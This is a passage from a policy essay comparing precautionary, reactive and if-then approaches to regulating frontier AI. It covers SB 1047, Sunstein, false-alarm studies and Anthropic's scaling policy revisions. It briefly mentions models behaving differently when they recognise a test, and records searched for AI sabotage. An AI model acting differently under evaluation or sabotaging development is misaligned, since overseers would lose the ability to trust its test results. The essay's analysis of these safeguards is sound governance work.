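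Newsom explicitly agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, although people often cite his veto as a victory for waiting. He supported safety protocols and "proactive guardrails", and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. His worry about small models is, if anything, an argument for a broader law. He objected to the bill's threshold, which he said did not follow from evidence about danger, rather than to acting early. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), he then turned to the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other experts to produce the analysis he wanted.

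In a statement published by the California State Senate, Wiener rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis and pointed out that the companies now faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers. Newsom wanted better evidence, but his veto delayed one way of getting it by removing a duty on developers to run the tests that would have been most informative to his experts. The experts could still study published research.

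### Penalties after harm and evaluation after release

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, objects more generally to early rules. Its *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) recommends an "innovation principle" instead. On this view, the great majority of inventions benefit society and carry modest, reversible risks, which markets, courts and existing laws can usually manage. It holds that governments should add rules only where these will not be enough and the potential harm is more than minor.

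ITIF sorts precautionary policies into those that ban a use of AI, those that require official permission for it, and those that impose costly conditions on it. It argues that such policies slow development, raise prices and weaken national security, among other things. For example, it estimates that a ban on self-driving vehicles could deprive the United States of up to $900 billion a year in savings from fewer crashes.

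ITIF would hold operators of AI systems responsible for harm their systems cause. If a bank's software wrongly refused loans, a regulator would ask whether customers had suffered, whether the bank had ways to check that the software worked as intended, and whether it had corrected the mistakes. Penalties would rise with the negligence and the damage, and would be small or zero if nobody suffered. ITIF criticises an Illinois law under which a mother could sue an amusement park for scanning her son's thumbprint without showing that the scan had hurt him.

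This is a sensible way to treat banks, which are easy to find and have enough money to pay. It does much less about an attacker who downloads a model and uses it against a hospital, because the attacker is the operator and is already breaking the law. ITIF would not hold the developer accountable, although the developer may have been the only party that could have prevented the attack.

ITIF had different dangers in mind, such as those from facial recognition, delivery robots and self-driving cars. It accepts that precaution makes sense for nuclear power, because a mistake there can be catastrophic. Its disagreement with *The Compendium* is therefore mostly about whether advanced AI is more like a delivery robot or a reactor. The rest of ITIF's argument depends on this classification, but it supports it with little more than quotations from two AI specialists, one of whom compares accidentally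 creating a hostile superintelligence to accidentally building a space station from Lego.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rules for Robots*, by the economist James Broughel, makes a similar exception for existential risks. Broughel wants regulators to begin by demonstrating, with hard evidence, that a problem exists and is substantial and, in most cases, systemic. A few striking examples of AI misinformation, for instance, would not prove that it had damaged an election. Without such evidence, he warns, governments will practise what a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency called "Ready! Fire! Aim!" rule-making. But he also says that existential risks deserve careful evaluation and will probably need special, potentially more aggressive solutions. His requirement suits problems that have already occurred many times, but he does not explain what evidence would demonstrate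 a problem that can occur only once.

The computer scientist Ion Stoica of the University of California, Berkeley, proposes a newer version of the reactive approach in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026). He criticises rules that certify a system before release, such as the European Union's AI Act, because a certifier would have to anticipate every task, tool and setting, including tools not yet invented. He would keep testing before release as a baseline but put most of the effort into continuous, independent assessment of how systems behave in use. Obligations would grow with a system's impact and autonomy, and companies that reported incidents and fixed them quickly would get some legal protection.

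Stoica is right that a certificate goes out of date. An AI agent that was harmless when it was certified may no longer be harmless once its owner connects it to a bank account. His comparison with people is less convincing. Society can wait for a person to commit a crime because one person can usually do only limited damage and the police can arrest the offender. A developer can run a million copies of a model, and the police can't detain a model as they would a person. The law also restricts people on the basis of capability when the stakes are high, which is why a surgeon needs a licence before the first operation. Stoica himself cites driving and medicine as activities that combine entry requirements with later oversight.

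He has a commercial interest in the question, though that does not make him wrong. He is co-founder and executive chairman of Arena, which evaluates AI models, and of two other technology companies. Companies like Arena could sell continuous independent evaluation.

### What precaution accepts

The best philosophical support for the reactive side is Sunstein's objection that every option carries risks. If a government that waits accepts the spread it foresees, then a government that demands proof of safety also accepts the loss of benefits that it foresees. Sunstein's examples include delayed medicines, but also energy and food. A country that rejects nuclear power may burn more coal, and a country that bans genetically modified food may lose "golden rice", a crop that promised health benefits in poor countries.

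His figures on arsenic in American drinking water show that a commitment to precaution does little to settle what a regulator should do. A stricter limit would have cost more than $200 million a year and saved between 5 and 112 lives a year. The cost per life saved would be at least $40 million on the low estimate of lives saved and about $1.8 million on the high one. A cautious regulator still has to decide which estimate to believe and how else the money could be used.

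In one respect, a precautionary government is more open to the charge of accepting harm than a reactive one. A regulator that bans a useful medical program directly keeps it from patients, whereas one that waits lets other people spread programs that may prove harmful. Anyone who thinks that causing a loss is worse than failing to prevent one should find the ban more troubling. Officials tend to feel the opposite, perhaps because a patient harmed by a product can complain to a newspaper, while a patient whom a banned product would have saved never finds out.

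However, Sunstein's argument does not favour waiting, because acting and waiting both harm people and someone must compare the harms. He accepts the weak form of the precautionary principle, and for this form he suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. An observatory would fit the first two of these responses.

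### Catastrophic and irreversible losses

The usual reply is that the two kinds of loss differ in size and permanence. If a rule delays a useful AI product by two years, society loses two years of benefits and then gets the product, but no one could recover later if the lack of a rule led to human extinction.

Sunstein himself did much to develop this reply, arguing in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that some risks justify extra precautions. When a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should give something up now to keep the option of preventing it later. When the worst case is catastrophic, they should take special precautions against it. Economists also use this idea of keeping options open, called option value, to argue for postponing legislation, so it can support either side, depending on which choice is harder to undo.

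*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gives three grounds for treating catastrophes specially. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from an unlikely but enormous disaster. Politicians may delay without good reason when the burdens of acting come now and the benefits come much later. And regulators sometimes face uncertainty rather than risk, meaning that they cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes. All three grounds seem to apply to AI. The second is also a reason to doubt that governments would act promptly on an observatory's reports.

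Druzin and colleagues argue that the international precautionary principle can apply to AI, partly because states have already extended it from the environment to public health and to dangerous technologies in general. That precedent supports the legal argument, but it doesn't settle whether the losses from regulating early differ in kind from the losses from waiting for evidence of harm.

Irreversibility alone cannot settle whether to regulate before harm is detected because, as Sunstein (2010) observes in *Irreversibility*, any loss is irreversible in a sense. If a patient dies because a regulator delayed a drug, approving the drug later does not reverse the death. The argument for precaution is stronger when it concerns whether the policy choice can be reversed, rather than whether the harm to victims can. A legislature that regulates too early can usually repeal the rule and keep most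 of the future benefits available, but if it allows a dangerous model's weights onto the internet, it cannot undo the downloads. There are exceptions on both sides, because a rule can drive away an industry for a generation, and people can adapt to some technologies that nobody can recall.

The scale of the possible harm matters more. Sunstein thinks that a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention, although the expected loss is one death. He also says that a huge investment to prevent a one-in-a-billion risk makes no sense unless the harm would be truly catastrophic. Extinction would be, so the symmetry between lost benefits and proliferation holds only for people who consider the probability of extinction negligible or believe that AI will prevent other catastrophes. The reply therefore strongly supports early rules for the few capabilities that could plausibly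 kill millions, but gives almost no support to early rules for loan software.

### False alarms and late action

History might show which mistake governments make more often. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001, examined 14 hazards, including radiation, asbestos and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The agency's *Twelve late lessons* explains that the editors asked when the first credible scientific warning of each hazard came and what the authorities then did or failed to do. In every case there were warnings but no preventive action. The editors also invited industry representatives to submit cases where precaution had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable examples.

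For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that somebody had described as over-regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had regulated a suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence", which they defined as 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. For this evidence, they relied first on reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then on national agencies, and on individual studies where there were no reviews.

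| How Hansen and Tickner classified the cases | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | About a third | Acid rain |
| Scientists had not settled the question | About a third | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Nobody had regulated the activity | Part of the rest | The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only one of several risks | Part of the rest | Nuclear power |
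| Reducing one risk would have increased another | Part of the rest | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with failures to act, and that fear of them is no reason to avoid precaution.

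The count, first published in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), was disputed the same year. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) welcomed the attempt but objected that the criteria labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. For example, the study had treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. Cox argued that such criteria could lead researchers to miss false alarms.

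Even if every classification is correct, 4 out of 88 is not the error rate of precaution, because the 88 are cases that critics chose to complain about and a true rate would require a list of all precautionary rules. The 14 failures in the agency's first volume are also a selection. Even with better sampling, a mistaken ban can stay among the unsettled cases forever, because few people use a product that a government keeps off the market, and nobody gathers the long record that would prove it safe. The study also sets aside the trade-offs between risks that are central to Sunstein's objection.

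The swine flu case also shows that acting on a false alarm can be reasonable. In January 1976 a new strain of influenza resembling the 1918 virus infected soldiers at a base in New Jersey. Experts believed that new strains always led to major epidemics, and President Ford committed $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million Americans received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came, and the programme led to some deaths.

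The 1968 pandemic had killed about 33,000 people in the United States and cost the country $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented all of a similar financial loss, the $135 million was worth spending at any probability of a pandemic above roughly 3.5%, before counting the lives on either side. One adviser suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The head of the Center for Disease Control and a few colleagues rejected this because distribution would take too long. They had reason to worry, since in 1957 doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before the main outbreaks. A stockpile is the kind of advance preparation that both MIRI and prof serious recommend, but its critics thought the response would still be too slow.

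A government would face the choice between the two mistakes less often if it could tell true warnings from false ones. The sociologist Allan Mazur studied 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s, including those about the pesticide DDT, birth control pills and nuclear weapons tests, with 30 to 50 years of hindsight. He reports that some features visible from the start, such as who first raised the alarm and its main sponsors' biases, help to separate true warnings from false ones. This is encouraging for an observatory, but most warnings about advanced AI concern things that no one has yet seen happen, so researchers have no comparable set of old cases to learn from.

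Asbestos is the standard example of acting too late. The European Environment Agency dates the first clear and credible warning to 1898, but Britain did not ban the material completely until 1999. Asbestos cancers usually take decades to appear, so by the time the death rates were plain, many more people had inhaled the fibres. This record is strong evidence against waiting for statistical proof, but weaker evidence against reactive regulation that acts on early signs of harm from use. An observatory in 1898 would have had the warning, and the outcome would have depended on whether the authorities were willing to act on it.

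Critics of precaution often cite American nuclear power as an example of too much caution. They say that fear after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island stopped the construction of new reactors and left the country dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner respond that the decline began before the accident. Of 191 reactors planned or under construction in September 1974, 57 already faced delays of a year or more. Fourteen months later, utilities had deferred 122 and cancelled nine, and they ordered only 11 reactors between 1975 and 1978. High interest costs and slower growth in electricity demand had caused much of the decline before the accident.

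This weakens the claim that precaution killed the industry, but it does not show that losing the reactors did no harm. Hansen and Tickner discuss accidents, waste and expense at length, but say little about the people who breathed the smoke from the coal plants that ran instead. Both camps complain that the harms they warn about are hard to see. The European Environment Agency says prevention has tangible, short-term costs, while the costs of inaction are vaguer and come later. prof serious says nobody can easily observe the applications that regulation kept people from developing.

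Nuclear power is also the technology for which ITIF accepts precaution, so opponents of precaution disagree about whether it was a mistake there. Anyone who compares AI to nuclear power has to decide first whether the American experience with reactors was a damaging overreaction or a reasonable sacrifice to avoid a disaster like Chernobyl.

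## The middle position: acting when a dangerous capability is detected

People who disagree about whether advanced AI is more like a nuclear reactor or a delivery robot might still agree on what to do if a test showed that a model could help somebody kill thousands of people. An if-then commitment is a promise or rule, made in advance, that a model with capability X must have safeguards Y, and that the developer will delay if those safeguards are not ready. Someone who expects X next year would agree to this to get the safeguards, and someone who never expects X could also agree because it would require little more than a series of tests.

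### How an if-then commitment works

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. His main example is a model that could guide a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction. Few people have the expertise to advise on such weapons, so a model that could replace them would greatly increase the number of people able to make one.

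The developer or regulator first names the capability, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. In his example, a model reaches the tripwire when its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Somebody has to decide what counts as "substantial" and which weapons are catastrophic, and Karnofsky accepts that the value of the commitment depends on such details.

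The next step is to build a test. Ideally, researchers would give determined novices some money, basic equipment and the model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use substitutes. They can set laboratory tasks about as difficult as the real work but with a harmless pathogen. They can also have an expert play the part of a future model over chat, to learn where novices most need help. The cheapest substitute, and the most common when Karnofsky wrote, is a set of questions about biology or chemistry.

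Answering questions is easier than guiding somebody through a real project, so a model that answers badly is probably far from the tripwire. Answering well doesn't show that a model is close to it. Testers can also underrate a model by prompting it badly, or overrate it because it has memorised similar problems.

Because the tests are so imprecise, safeguards should be required when a model seems to be approaching the tripwire rather than when it has clearly reached it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set a sixfold safety margin in its first policy, measured in "effective compute" (the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms). Anthropic also tested whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. A model that only just passed one test could therefore quadruple in effective compute before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 short of the danger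 level.

Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise buffer. Anthropic (2026) also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer. It judged that this had posed little risk, but for a year it had only partly put the most exact part of its commitment into practice.

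Karnofsky's example requires two safeguards once a model passes the tripwire. First, the developer may offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice. A red team attacks this safeguard and certifies it only if every attack fails. Second, the developer must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. This requirement also rules out publishing the weights.

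A developer that cannot provide these safeguards must not release the model or even store it. In practice, this means pausing development when tests show that a model is getting close to a dangerous capability.

Early company policies differed in how firmly they tied safeguards to capabilities. OpenAI graded models as low, medium, high or critical risk. It would release only models whose risk was medium or below with safeguards in place, and would continue developing only those at high or below. Google DeepMind made a looser commitment. It listed dangerous capabilities and possible safeguards, but would decide case by case which safeguards each capability required.

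### Precautionary by timing, reactive by default

An if-then commitment is precautionary in its timing because a capability triggers it, but it also lets development continue until a test gives a reason to stop. *The Compendium* attacked this second feature. Which feature matters more depends on what happens when a test is inconclusive, as tests for biological weapons risk usually have been.

Anthropic (2026) explained in February that its models could now pass most of the quick and easy biology tests. The company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

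A model in this zone goes on sale without extra safeguards if the regulator has to prove danger, but not if the developer has to prove safety. From October 2024, Anthropic required itself to make the case that a model was far enough from each threshold. When it could not do so for biological weapons, it applied the stricter safeguards in May 2025. This is a mild version of the reversed burden of proof that Sachs defended, since the company had to do a good deal of engineering but did not have to give up the product. An if-then rule that required safeguards only after danger was proven would be much closer to waiting for harm.

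The effect on proliferation depends on whom the commitment binds. If a test reveals the danger before release, the developer withholds the model until the safeguard is built, so a long response lag does not expose the public to that particular model. But the delay does not stop the diffusion lag from running out. If a rival is four months behind and has made no such commitment, the commitment delays the capability's spread by four months. It also permits the spread of everything short of the tripwire, including the research methods that other developers will use to reach it.

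Sometimes testers will find the capability only after release, because they have learned to prompt the model better or somebody has given it new tools. Under a "retroactive" if-then commitment, if later tests showed that a model already in use had the capability, its developer would have to add specified safeguards or withdraw it. A company that runs the model on its own servers could do this within days, but one that had published the weights could not. A sensible rule would therefore require a wider safety margin before a developer publishes weights than before it sells access.

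### The dispute of 2023

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a company's set of if-then commitments for its most advanced models. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, advised companies on these policies when it was called ARC Evals. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published in September 2023, defines an RSP as a statement of what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections and when continuing would be too dangerous. A good policy would also cover how the developer tests, how it responds if the protections fall short, and how outsiders can check that it kept its commitments.

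METR thought some delays could be long. If AI could cause human extinction, or hasten that danger by automating AI research, adequate protection might require major advances in basic science. A policy might then commit the company to an indefinite pause. METR also expected voluntary promises to be insufficient. A month after publication, it edited the page because readers worried that it was presenting these policies as a good substitute for regulation.

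That October, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, called RSPs "pauses done right" in an essay of that title. He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, and could ask companies to write that condition into their policies. He thought companies and governments would accept a pause tied to a concrete test more readily than an immediate one with no stated end. He acknowledged that this offered little to people who wanted AI development to stop altogether, but considered a complete stop unrealistic.

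Siméon Campos, who runs the French organisation SaferAI, responded within two weeks with *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. He pointed out that risk management in established industries starts by stating what probability and severity of harm are tolerable, then works out the safeguards from there. RSPs, he argued, skipped this step, and their thresholds were vague enough for a company to promise a great deal and deliver little. He also objected that the name "responsible scaling" made continued scaling sound safe before anyone had shown that it was.

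Campos's criticism is consistent with the European Commission's account of proportionality, in which a society first chooses its level of protection, whereas under an RSP the company chooses it. His alternative has the same problem as the numerical thresholds in *Affirmative safety*, which nobody could calculate well enough to apply. Using a tripwire requires less knowledge, since testers can sometimes establish that a model can do something dangerous without knowing how often harm would follow.

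Karnofsky joined the argument at the end of the month with *We're Not Ready*. He wrote that if the decision were his alone, the whole world would pause. Since it was not, he supported RSPs as the best option available and a compromise with people who did not share his fears. He was unsure whether a pause observed by only some developers would do any good. Hubinger recommended RSPs for a somewhat different reason, presenting them as the better kind of pause.

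All of this left open what a company would do if a test result required it to stop while its rivals carried on. METR had foreseen this problem and suggested a clause that would let a developer continue if it thought the risk from other developers was unacceptable and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would then have to warn its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

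### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic published the first of these policies, and by early 2026 eleven other companies had adopted similar ones. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

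Anthropic's main stated reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

The company gave two other reasons. First, it had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but its test results were too ambiguous to make a strong case, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Second, it would later need some safeguards that no single company could provide alone. The research organisation RAND had described security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

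In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, on the research blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a high threshold. Such a declaration could have led to expensive safeguards or a pause. Capability triggers generally have this weakness when the company that would have to add the safeguards or pause also interprets the test.

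The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry:

| | Before version 3.0 | Since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are missing | Anthropic implied that it would pause, with an exception if a rival was going ahead without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic must delay only if it has a clear lead, or if all rivals at the same level have strong safeguards that it has yet to match |
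| Safeguards for later models | Escalating levels, two of them beyond current capabilities | Safeguards for the next level only |
| Protection of weights against theft by states | A future requirement | A recommendation to the industry |
| Goals for safety work | Broad standards, largely undefined at the higher levels | A public "roadmap" of specific goals, which Anthropic does not treat as binding |
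| Account of overall risk | Reports on individual models | A Risk Report every three to six months, which must also cover certain models in use only inside the company |

The policy still requires a company to delay in two situations, when it has a clear lead and when its rivals are all being careful. These are the situations in which delay would disadvantage it least. The policy requires no delay in the hard case, when a close rival has poor safeguards. Leahy and his co-authors could fairly cite this as evidence that the companies' "reactive framework" had failed because of race dynamics.

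The change was smaller than it looks, however, because the old promise already had an exception. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor on the way to causing a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened it to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. After that, the old promise no longer clearly bound the company in that situation either.

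Four revisions followed between April and July 2026, and none restored the commitment to pause. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic could still pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of the Risk Reports. Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4 changed the threshold for automated research and required Anthropic to share the complete Risk Report with at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page, on 2 December.

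Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first and then warmed to it. They reason that Anthropic had three choices: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause later, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third because using the clause would tempt the company to understate how much risk it was adding. They also point out that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards, and that no other frontier developer was explaining its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

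Even so, their worries are substantial. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Other companies might use the new version as an excuse to weaken their promises without publishing anything in return. A Risk Report that calls the danger unacceptable while justifying release will alarm people less than a pause would have. Some people also lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe its promise was firmer than it was.

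Williams and Freund are probably right that candour is better than a promise nobody will keep. But the promise was valuable partly because breaking it would have embarrassed Anthropic, and withdrawing it weakened that pressure. Anthropic's main stated reason for giving up its trigger was that no rule bound its competitors, so governments could remove that reason by passing a law that bound them all.

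Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, defended it partly by arguing that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". Williams and Freund reply that if competition is the problem, Anthropic must, by its own logic, push harder for regulation.

### A threshold met by forecast

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had reached one of its most serious thresholds, for automated AI research. Faster research could bring all the other dangers sooner. Under the company's policy, the threshold is met if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is causing a "dramatic acceleration" of progress.

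For the second condition, Anthropic must observe or expect its models' capabilities improving at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Since progress compounds, doubling the rate means squaring the yearly gain. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow about 81-fold at the doubled rate. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

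This threshold leaves little margin. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must work before overall progress doubles. Because computing power grows at its usual pace, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast as before. Improving them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, the gain from labour must be the square of the gain in algorithms, or four to nine times. Each discovery also makes the next one harder, so she puts the current gain at perhaps ten times, with great uncertainty. Anthropic notes in the policy that earlier and more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

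*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the stock-market listing filings that led up to the company's announcement. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current models. A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

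Outsiders suspected an earlier date. In May, METR (2026) reported that Anthropic's first Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. The second Risk Report, in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but said it was plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the published material that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by early November.

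The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such measurement. That uncertainty is tolerable if crossing the threshold only leads to more care, but the measurement would be a poor basis for ordering a company to shut down its research.

Anthropic had also changed the definition a week before the date that the August report covered. Under version 3.4, a steady rate of progress does not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic reasonably explained that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and it eventually declared the threshold met. But in February it had replaced an earlier research threshold, two weeks after writing that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed it. Repeated revisions, even with good reasons for each, can leave outsiders unable to tell whether the threshold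 or the model's capabilities have changed.

The public could not check the evidence either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The concern is legitimate, but it exposes a conflict in the middle position, because publishing evidence that a dangerous capability has been detected may help spread that capability. A government inspector bound to secrecy could see the evidence without passing it to rivals.

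Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to pursue ambitious security research, check its models' goals systematically, and keep records of all its critical development work, which AI will search for signs of sabotage or theft. The company must also become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists a goal of this kind, for biological and chemical weapons, as complete since 6 October, almost three months early. But meeting the threshold does not by itself require the company to delay anything.

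Anthropic's trigger has moved up a row in the table at the start of this report, from a capability test to a forecast, so the policy is now more precautionary about when Anthropic responds. The response itself has become less precautionary, because it is now mostly research and monitoring. Anthropic can still choose to do more. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November. Competitors and governments cannot rely on such a pause, because it is optional.

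### Triggers written into law

Supporters of if-then commitments hoped to win political support that demands for an immediate halt could not, and they have had some success. Anthropic credits policies like its own with informing California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, all of which call on frontier developers to write and publish plans for catastrophic risk. No comparable government has adopted a halt like the one MIRI proposes. But these measures mostly wrote the documentation requirements of an RSP into law, and a duty to publish a plan is much weaker than a duty to stop when a test fails. Anthropic also wrote in February that discussion of safety had yet to gain meaningful traction in the federal government.

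Some of the industry has since moved towards more direct limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls for legislation that would include "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable. His proposal is stricter than his company's original if-then policy because a speed limit applies all the time rather than only after a test.

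Under a contingent statute, the legislature would pass the strict rule in advance, and the rule would take effect when a stated condition was met. Lawmakers have long used this device. In 1890 the US Congress let sugar, coffee and some other goods enter free of duty, but required the President to impose duties on these goods from any country he found to be taxing American goods unfairly. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement two years later in *Field v. Clark*, reasoning that Congress had made the policy and the President only had to determine whether the condition had been met.

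An AI statute of this kind might at first require only testing and reporting. If a public laboratory then certified that any company's model could guide a novice in making a biological weapon, thirty days later nobody could publish the weights of an equally capable model without a licence. If the nearest rival were four months behind, this rule would take effect three months before the rival caught up, while an ordinary bill that took two years would come far too late. The rule would also bind the rival, at least if it were in the same country. No company would need to sacrifice its lead, and having to do so was the reason Anthropic gave for abandoning its own promise.

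The condition that triggers the rule is hard to write. Anthropic found that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance, and a legislature is slower than a board. Lawmakers could instead describe the capability in words and let an agency choose the tests, but then the rule would no longer tighten automatically, because a reluctant agency could keep asking for another study. A numerical threshold is easier to apply. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, which gives its developer extra duties. But this threshold measures size rather than danger, which was Newsom's complaint about SB 1047.

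The certifier should also be independent of the developers, since a company that will lose sales if its model fails has a reason not to test it thoroughly. Independence matters even more because some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Because a false alarm could shut down useful work, the statute could let the restriction lapse after a year unless the laboratory renews its finding. This would weaken Sunstein's objection that precaution ignores the harm it causes, although a year's restriction would still be a heavy burden on a company whose model was harmless.

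The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, recommends a looser strategy called "radical optionality". Governments would build legal powers and channels of information now so they can act quickly later, and would avoid heavy rules in the meantime. Under a contingent statute, legislators settle in advance what will happen when a condition is met, whereas radical optionality leaves that decision to the officials in office at the time and gives them the means to carry it out. This makes it better suited to unforeseen dangers, but less reliable if officials are reluctant to act.

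The strategy has much in common with the observatory that prof serious proposed and with MIRI's off switch, which suggests that the preparations are less controversial than the decision to use them. Defenders of reactive regulation can accept reporting duties and emergency powers because these measures leave developers mostly free, and critics can accept them because they shorten the delay in responding.

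The agreement is likely to break down over open-weight models. Nobody can recall published weights, so a government that wants to be able to act later might need at least one fairly heavy rule from the start, requiring a check before developers release the most capable of these models. The small companies in Lofgren's letter, which build on free models, would most want to avoid that kind of rule.

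## When waiting pays: what formal models show

The strategy of building legal powers now and using them later draws on the economic idea of option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until one knows more. Economists have worked out when this gain outweighs the losses from waiting, and several have applied the reasoning to AI. Both sides of the dispute over timing appeal to option value, one to support waiting before legislating and the other to support waiting before deploying.

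### Waiting to legislate and waiting to deploy

In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) argues for waiting to legislate. He borrows the term "real option" from finance, where it means the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. A company with a mining licence, for example, can watch the price of copper for a year before it digs. He thinks a regulator holds a similar option and, by acting now, gives up the chance to act with better information. He therefore sees a widening gap between technology and law as often a reason to wait, since a legislature that hurries to close it may write rules for the wrong problems.

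He answers critics who say that society can't wait by pointing to the rules and powers American regulators already have. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI, in addition to existing powers over consumer protection and product recalls. He would leave speculative risks to the federal government rather than the states, and he considers detection more important than prevention for existential risks. He accepts that waiting leaves companies unsure what the law will be, which is one reason large ones lobby for federal rules.

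An older literature uses the same reasoning to argue for waiting to build. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict an activity to some extent if its environmental damage is uncertain and permanent. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who treat the average of the possible outcomes as certain will make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

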